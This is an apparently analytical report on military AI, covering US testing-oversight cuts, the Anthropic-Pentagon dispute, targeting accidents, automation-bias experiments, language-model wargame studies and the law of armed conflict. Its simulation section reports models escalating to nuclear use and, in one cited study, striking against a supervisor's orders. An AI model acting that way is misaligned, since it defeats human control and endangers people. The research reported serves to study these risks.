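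### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to check whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office gives an independent second opinion. That independence matters because a service that has spent years on a weapon usually wants it to pass.

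Hegseth cut the office in May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. It had 94 employees (82 civilians and 12 in uniform), according to The Washington Times (2025), and he ordered it down to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The order reduced the total by about half and the civilian staff by 63 percent. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives a steeper drop, from 126 civilian positions to 30, because it counts authorised posts, including empty ones. The office sent out six layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a government-wide pause on layoffs in November, and later regained some staff.

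Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that wasn't required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. Former officials disagreed about the consequences. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), some said the office's second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety. Others warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Pentagon was giving up critical independent oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later partly agreed with the critics. GAO's finding that the testing office had less capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems is evidence of weaker oversight, but it doesn't show that the weapons have become worse.

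Under a Senate committee's proposal, the new drone command would have its own operational test authority for autonomous weapons, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would know the technology well, but they would work for the organisation with the strongest interest in fielding it. Project Agincourt's leaders do not intend to wait for Congress. They wrote on 30 November that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities" if no legislation comes, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

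In a review published in October 2026, GAO auditors also surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets that the department adopted in 2021. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon accepted the auditors' advice to fix the staffing but had not acted on it by 22 October. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Without a similar survey from before 2025, it is also impossible to tell from the answers whether practice has got worse.

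### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon clashed over the "any lawful use" clause with Anthropic, whose model Claude was running in classified systems, including Maven. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

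Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell answered that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid a use than about any use the department planned. The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits, and that a supplier with a veto might use it in the middle of an operation.

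Anthropic refused the clause. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. OpenAI had already reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, hours before the war with Iran began. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
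|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two courts reached different results largely because the two laws are worded differently. The appeals court held that the second law covers a supplier with no hostile intent, and it did not reject the California court's reading of the first law.

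The government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the second law as also requiring malice. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped procedures it owed the company before acting, but considered the error harmless.

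Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling. It points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

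The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three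 major cases since 2018. By early October the Pentagon had said it no longer used Anthropic's products and had removed Claude from Maven.

The Pentagon gave up an outside limit on how it could use the model and accepted the disruption of replacing a working tool to do so. It also had a real safety argument, because software that stops following commands during an operation is dangerous too. Neither court found that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon.

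### Evidence of caution in Washington

President Trump's directive of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains more about safety than Hegseth's memo. It requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" there means being able to monitor and correct a system. The directive also orders agencies to submit common testing methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for AI, and it makes commanders responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful.

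Other parts of the directive push towards faster deployment and fewer outside limits. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers" to deployment and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with waivers of up to a year. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that accountability rests with the military chain of command, not with external regulators. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the passages on civil liberties as lip service.

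Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its guidance. The guidance had banned agencies from using AI to take people out of decisions on launching nuclear weapons. The repeal removed that ban but left in place a separate safeguard in the defence act for fiscal 2025, in which Congress made it US policy to keep requiring human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

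The directive gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the requirements for lower-risk systems. It is not publicly clear whether Hegseth has issued the update. If he has not, the 2023 version still applies.

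Some new Pentagon rules are stricter. Since 8 September, developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The department has loosened checks most where they delay fielding or let someone outside the chain of command say no.

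### China: worried officers and a leadership in a hurry

China publishes no equivalent of Hegseth's memo or GAO's audits, so outsiders learn most about its attitude to risk from what Chinese officers and engineers write for each other.

Much of that writing expresses concern about military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The PLA has not seen combat recently, so it has little data of its own for training such systems. In July 2025 *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, carried an article warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. These authors do not make procurement decisions, and some may stress a problem because they want funding to solve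 it. But their articles are evidence that the PLA knows about the main hazards.

The Communist Party's control of the PLA gives China's leaders their own reason for caution. Political officers share command with military officers, and software that made decisions alone would bypass both. The *South China Morning Post* reported in June 2024 that researchers at a PLA college had built a virtual commander with full authority over simulated campaigns. They confined it to the laboratory because the Party does not let machines command troops.

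The same concern for control can make decision software attractive. For about a decade the PLA has used a slogan, the "five incapables", to criticise officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A leadership that doubts its officers' competence may prefer a machine's recommendation. It would also like the detailed view of the battlefield that such systems are meant to give headquarters.

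Xi has given the PLA modernisation goals to meet by 2027, the year of its centenary, and in October 2025 the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent forces. But China's formal rules on testing have become more demanding. Regulations that took effect in February 2022 require performance tests, operational tests and further checks once equipment is in service.

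Corruption makes it difficult to know how effective those rules are. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public to report corrupt procurement since 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, became defence minister, lost the post within months and had been expelled from the Party for bribery by June 2024. Bribed officials can approve faulty weapons under any regulations, and would do so even without competition from the United States.

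China has therefore accepted some risk by setting fast timetables for a force with little combat data. It is unknown whether China has also lowered the standard a weapon must meet before units receive it, so American officials who assume that it has are guessing.

### Russia: Ukraine and Washington

Russia was willing to field immature robots before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle, in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from a Defence Ministry institute reported that operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The army adopted it the next year. The developers may have fixed the worst faults by then, but that was quick for a vehicle with such a poor record, and no major war required the army to move that fast.

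The war in Ukraine has since changed how Russia buys drones. Volunteer groups and small firms supply many of them directly to units, outside the Defence Ministry's slow acceptance process, and soldiers discover the defects in use. A drone whose signal is jammed will probably miss anyway, so a unit loses little by switching to unreliable targeting software. The software can also endanger civilians near the target, but a commander under fire has less reason to consider that danger.

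Ukraine faces the same jamming as Russia and has also rushed to fit drones with automatic guidance, even though it is not a rival of the United States and depends on American support. This is good evidence that the fighting itself explains much of Russia's haste with small drones.

Rivalry with the United States is easier to see in Russia's strategic weapons. In March 2018 Putin presented the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, as answers to American missile defences. An explosion near a test range on the White Sea in August 2019 killed at least five specialists from Russia's nuclear agency. US officials said a crew had been recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed, but Russia has not confirmed this. If they are right, Moscow accepted a serious accident risk to keep up with Washington two and a half years before the invasion. But the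 danger came from a reactor, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part.

The two pressures partly overlap. The United States has given Ukraine weapons and intelligence, and Russian leaders describe the war as a fight with the whole West. Samuel Bendett's study *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) treats the two together. However, the immediate threat to the drones Russia uses every day is jamming by Ukrainian units.

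### Rivalry or something else?

American officials, including Hegseth, say rivalry is the reason. Trump claims in his June directive that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He offers no evidence, and Chinese officers' writings do not fit the claim very well. In the race models, though, such a belief can make a government rush even if it is wrong. Chinese scholars are watching Washington too, and an analysis from Fudan University describes the June directive as redefining the US government's relationship with the country's leading AI companies.

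Domestic politics explains the testing cuts at least as well as competition with China does. The cuts applied to all weapons, with or without AI, and came during a wider reduction of the federal workforce. Hegseth justified them partly as a way to save money. His AI strategy also attacks diversity programmes and "utopian idealism", which have little to do with how fast China is progressing.

War is also a factor, though it began after the January memo and so can't explain it. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Anthropic designation, partly because the United States was in a major military conflict.

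The influence of commercial interests is harder to trace. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, two of the three leaders of the Pentagon's study of future warfare, run companies that sell to the armed forces. Anthropic gave up military revenue to keep its restrictions, and OpenAI gained business when it did. Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to restrain the military, but it shows that companies do not always push for fewer limits.

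The Barrier Removal Board's waivers would help to distinguish between these explanations. Rivalry would be the better explanation if officials skipped a test after learning of a specific Chinese system, and if the waivers were mostly for weapons meant for a war over Taiwan. Waivers spread evenly across office software and weapons would suggest a general dislike of regulation. If many waivers followed requests from suppliers or came just before a funding deadline, commercial and budget pressure would be more likely.

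Evidence of changes over time would also help. If Trump's understanding with Xi reduces tension but the Pentagon's approval times keep shrinking, competition with China probably wasn't the main cause. For Russia, researchers could check whether the Defence Ministry brings volunteer-built drones back under normal acceptance trials once the fighting in Ukraine stops. For China, they would need test results and accident reports from before and after Xi set his deadlines, but the PLA publishes neither.

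## What has gone wrong, and what do experiments show?

People who warn about military AI may be worried that the software will misidentify something, that its users will trust it too much, or that a mistake or a very fast response will turn a crisis into a war. These dangers need different remedies. A more accurate classifier won't make a crew check its output, and a system that works perfectly may still fire before anyone has had time to negotiate. Accidents provide the best evidence on misidentification and overtrust. For escalation, researchers have little evidence beyond false alarms and war games.

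### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is older than modern AI. Its computer sorts radar tracks by fixed rules and shows the crew what each one appears to be. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The battery then sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder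 had lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not always display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler check. Its crew also had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around them because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The operators' screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator of a Tornado jet. The British inquiry concluded that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as the jet's path changed. US Central Command found that the operators had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

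In early April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traced both shootings to decisions made years earlier. Army tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) destroyed friendly aircraft. The 18 percent is a share of engagements, so it doesn't show how many friendly aircraft the radars tracked without incident.

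A human formally made the decision to fire on the Tornado, but this provided little protection because the Patriot crew had no independent information to check the screen against and had learned not to look for any. Similar mistakes still happen. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, though both aviators ejected safely. It is not clear that AI played any part in the mistake.

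### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, as the American campaign against Iran began, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Trump administration first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

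Most public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Many newspapers repeated Bloomberg's account, but that does not independently confirm it. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late September.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, walls separated it from the military area, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The New York Times had reported earlier that targeting officials used images about seven years old in which no school was visible. The two accounts are not fully consistent, because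 images that old would date from about 2019, after the football field appeared.

Maven, the AI-enabled targeting platform, helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, Maven's maker, answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near proposed targets, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab school.

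No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target or merely passed along a bad database entry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available report establishes that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. It is also unknown how long anyone spent checking the site. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, but this doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets beforehand.

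In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the findings. No public count of mistaken strikes exists for the whole campaign, so the Minab strike cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

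### Gaza

Israel's army used two decision-support systems in Gaza. Gospel suggested buildings to strike, and Lavender flagged people as likely militants. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The army denied this and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

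In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, responsibility shifts from hurried reviewers to the people who set the threshold. Civilians may be in no less danger, because a lower threshold produces more names and more mistakes among them.

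Gaza's Health Ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. It does not separate civilians from fighters in its total, or deaths in AI-supported strikes from other deaths, so outsiders cannot calculate how many civilians died because of AI systems, or how many would have died if officers had picked the targets by hand under the same rules.

### How readily do people follow a machine?

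Automation bias is relying too heavily on a machine's output. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine that is more reliable than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

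People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more deferential, but the differences are modest. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

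Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. The estimates were about 8 and 18 percent when the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for practice scores and other differences. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the rounds in which the AI disagreed with them.

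This is encouraging evidence that soldiers can avoid trusting machines too much, although it can't show that West Point's training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were not in combat. The test also measured only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. It could not measure failures to act because a machine raised no alarm, which is the error officials described at Minab.

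Better software won't necessarily solve this. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a system get the last 500 tracks right has less reason to check the next one.

### A false alarm and a wargame

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm in a Soviet bunker signalled a missile launch, the World Economic Forum (2018) recounts. Early-warning satellites seemed to have detected one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently fooled the satellites.

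Petrov had an independent sensor to consult, which the Patriot crew lacked, and he was willing to doubt his screen. But he could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate, so it is hard to say how close the alarm came to causing a war.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to allow, and some used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, and the report suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A single exploratory game can reveal a route to war that planners have overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is or whether the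 same players would have reached a similar crisis with slower weapons.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models make the decisions in simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each run, eight copies of one model each led an invented country and chose actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options.

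Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more elaborate game and ran it 21 times, for 329 turns in total. Two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached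 or exceeded a given level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts and signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, but this doesn't mean that both used nuclear weapons. Because the levels are cumulative, a model that went straight to threatening a strategic strike may count in the tactical column without having fired anything. All-out war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, once, by the fourth turn of a crisis about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two outcomes as the model's own choices, which the main text contradicts.

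More tellingly, no model ever picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games and rarely reached the tactical level in them. When games had a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent of them. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

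*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in August, was a larger and simpler test. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and repeated every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

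GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It reached the tactical level in 64 percent of Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because each game gives the model many chances to escalate, while each question gives it only one. The rest probably reflects the difference between playing to win against an opponent and choosing an answer from a menu. Either way, the design of the test greatly affects how dangerous the model looks.

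### Why governments may behave differently

A language model responding to a prompt lacks the advisers, allies, domestic opponents and family within missile range that a president has in a real crisis. It also learned about crises partly from histories, novels and strategy papers in which they tend to escalate. Researchers also decide which options it gets. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation, which was not among the original options.

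Few of these studies compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) does, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers overlapped considerably with those of human players but were more aggressive in some respects. Because the human players knew that nobody would die, they may have answered differently than they would in a real crisis.

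The simulations are better evidence about language models as advisers than about how leaders think. When the models in the August study were asked each crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see one confident answer and couldn't tell that the next run might contradict it. This inconsistency is a good reason for caution about the Pentagon's plan to use AI agents in campaign planning.

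### The case for faster and more precise systems

People also make terrible targeting decisions without AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. Patriot's record also includes successes. Crews have little time to respond to a ballistic missile, and the nine that Patriot destroyed in 2003 might have killed far more people than its two mistakes did.

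Software could also catch errors that tired analysts miss. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, proposed systems that would warn of civilians entering a target area, recognise protected symbols and compare old images of a site with new ones. Such a comparison might have saved the school in Minab. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and the tool has already found some anomalies, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg.

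The evidence for this optimistic case is thin, and much of it measures speed or staffing rather than civilian deaths. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, for example, used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most writing on AI and war focuses on risks and ethics rather than the bargaining advantages AI might bring, so the lack of evidence for benefits may partly reflect a lack of research. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without AI support under similar conditions.

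Software that makes targeting more accurate could still leave civilians worse off if it also makes strikes much easier to plan. Suppose officers working by hand approve 100 targets a day and get 2 percent of them wrong, which results in two mistaken strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets them approve 1,000 targets a day, the result is ten mistaken strikes. Whether that happens depends on how many targets commanders want to hit, and in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign they hit more than 1,000.

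## What law applies to military AI?

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, a strike that software helped to plan has to pass the same tests as one that officers planned by hand. IHL treaties do not mention AI, but the United States, China and Russia all accepted in Geneva in 2019 that the law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly affirmed this by a large majority in resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

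Much of the detail is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China and Russia are parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so its core rules bind the United States only as customary law, meaning practice that states follow because they accept it as legally required.

### One proposed strike

If a decision-support system flags a warehouse at the edge of a town as a store for attack drones, an officer has to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions before approving a strike.

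The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A warehouse full of drones qualifies, but one full of flour normally doesn't. A software score cannot establish whether a particular building is a military objective. If an area has 1,000 similar buildings and 10 of them hold drones, software that finds nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian buildings will propose about 29 targets. About 20 of those, or roughly two-thirds, will be civilian, even though the software classified 98 percent of the civilian buildings correctly.

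The Protocol requires attackers to treat a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, as civilian if in doubt. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual rejected this kind of legal presumption until July 2023. It now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise.

Now suppose recent video confirms that the warehouse holds drones. Proportionality forbids the strike if the officer expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software might estimate from phone signals that 12 people sleep next door, but it can't calculate how many deaths destroying 200 drones would justify, because the law gives no formula for weighing the two. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. The advantage also depends on facts the system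 may not have, such as whether the enemy is about to attack.

Precautions are practical steps that reduce harm. The officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and call off the strike if the building turns out to be civilian. Here that could mean checking the date of the satellite image, using a smaller bomb and waiting until the neighbours have gone to work. What is feasible depends on the situation. The Patriot crew of 2003 had about a minute, but a strike on a warehouse can usually wait a day, so a long list of targets is a poor excuse for skipping checks. Better software can raise the standard, because a headquarters with a tool that compares old and new images in seconds can hardly claim that the comparison wasn't feasible.

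The Protocol places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, reads IHL as requiring human judgement. This reading is reasonable, but the treaty does not state it explicitly or specify how long before the explosion the judgement may be made. The officer in this example judges a known building, whereas an officer who launches an autonomous drone has to judge before anyone knows which target it will find.

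### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state starts to study or develop the weapon and continues until the state adopts it. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. To answer the last question for an autonomous weapon, they need to know how often it picks the wrong target and under what conditions.

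China took on this duty when it joined the Protocol in 1983, and Russia inherited it from the Soviet Union, which ratified in 1989. The United States has no such treaty duty, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, before the Protocol existed, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous weapons. Because the American reviews rest on policy, a defense secretary can change how they work, although changing the procedure does not make an unlawful weapon lawful. Hegseth changed the procedure in September, when he set a deadline for reviews of counter-drone weapons.

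Each government reviews its own weapons because Article 36 creates no international body to do so. The article also sets no common method and doesn't require governments to publish anything. Only a minority of the Protocol's 174 parties have told others that they hold regular reviews. Governments keep the results secret partly because a good review describes a weapon's weaknesses, which an enemy could exploit. The Pentagon has released a few reviews, including one from 1997 of a combat shotgun. China and Russia appear to publish none, so outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer ever examined Russia's V2U drone.

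Article 36 reviews are also hard to apply to software. Maven recommends targets but does not fire on them, so a government may decide that such a platform is not a weapon, means or method of warfare and needs no review. Updates are also a problem, because Article 36 does not specify how large a change must be before a weapon counts as new. If lawyers approve a drone in January and its maker retrains the vision model in March, the drone looks the same but may now misidentify buses as missile trucks.

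### Where civilian AI law stops

The main laws written specifically for AI do not cover armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, which Pearson calls the most comprehensive AI regulation to date, does not apply to systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells one vision model to both an army and a police force must therefore follow the Act for the police force's use. If only the army uses the model, the Act does not apply, even if the supplier is a private company.

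The Act's preamble justifies this partly by saying that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU therefore leaves the matter to IHL, which has no specific rules on AI.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first international AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States signed the day it opened, but matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", so its signature does not affect the Pentagon's weapons. China and Russia have not signed.

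### National rules in the three countries

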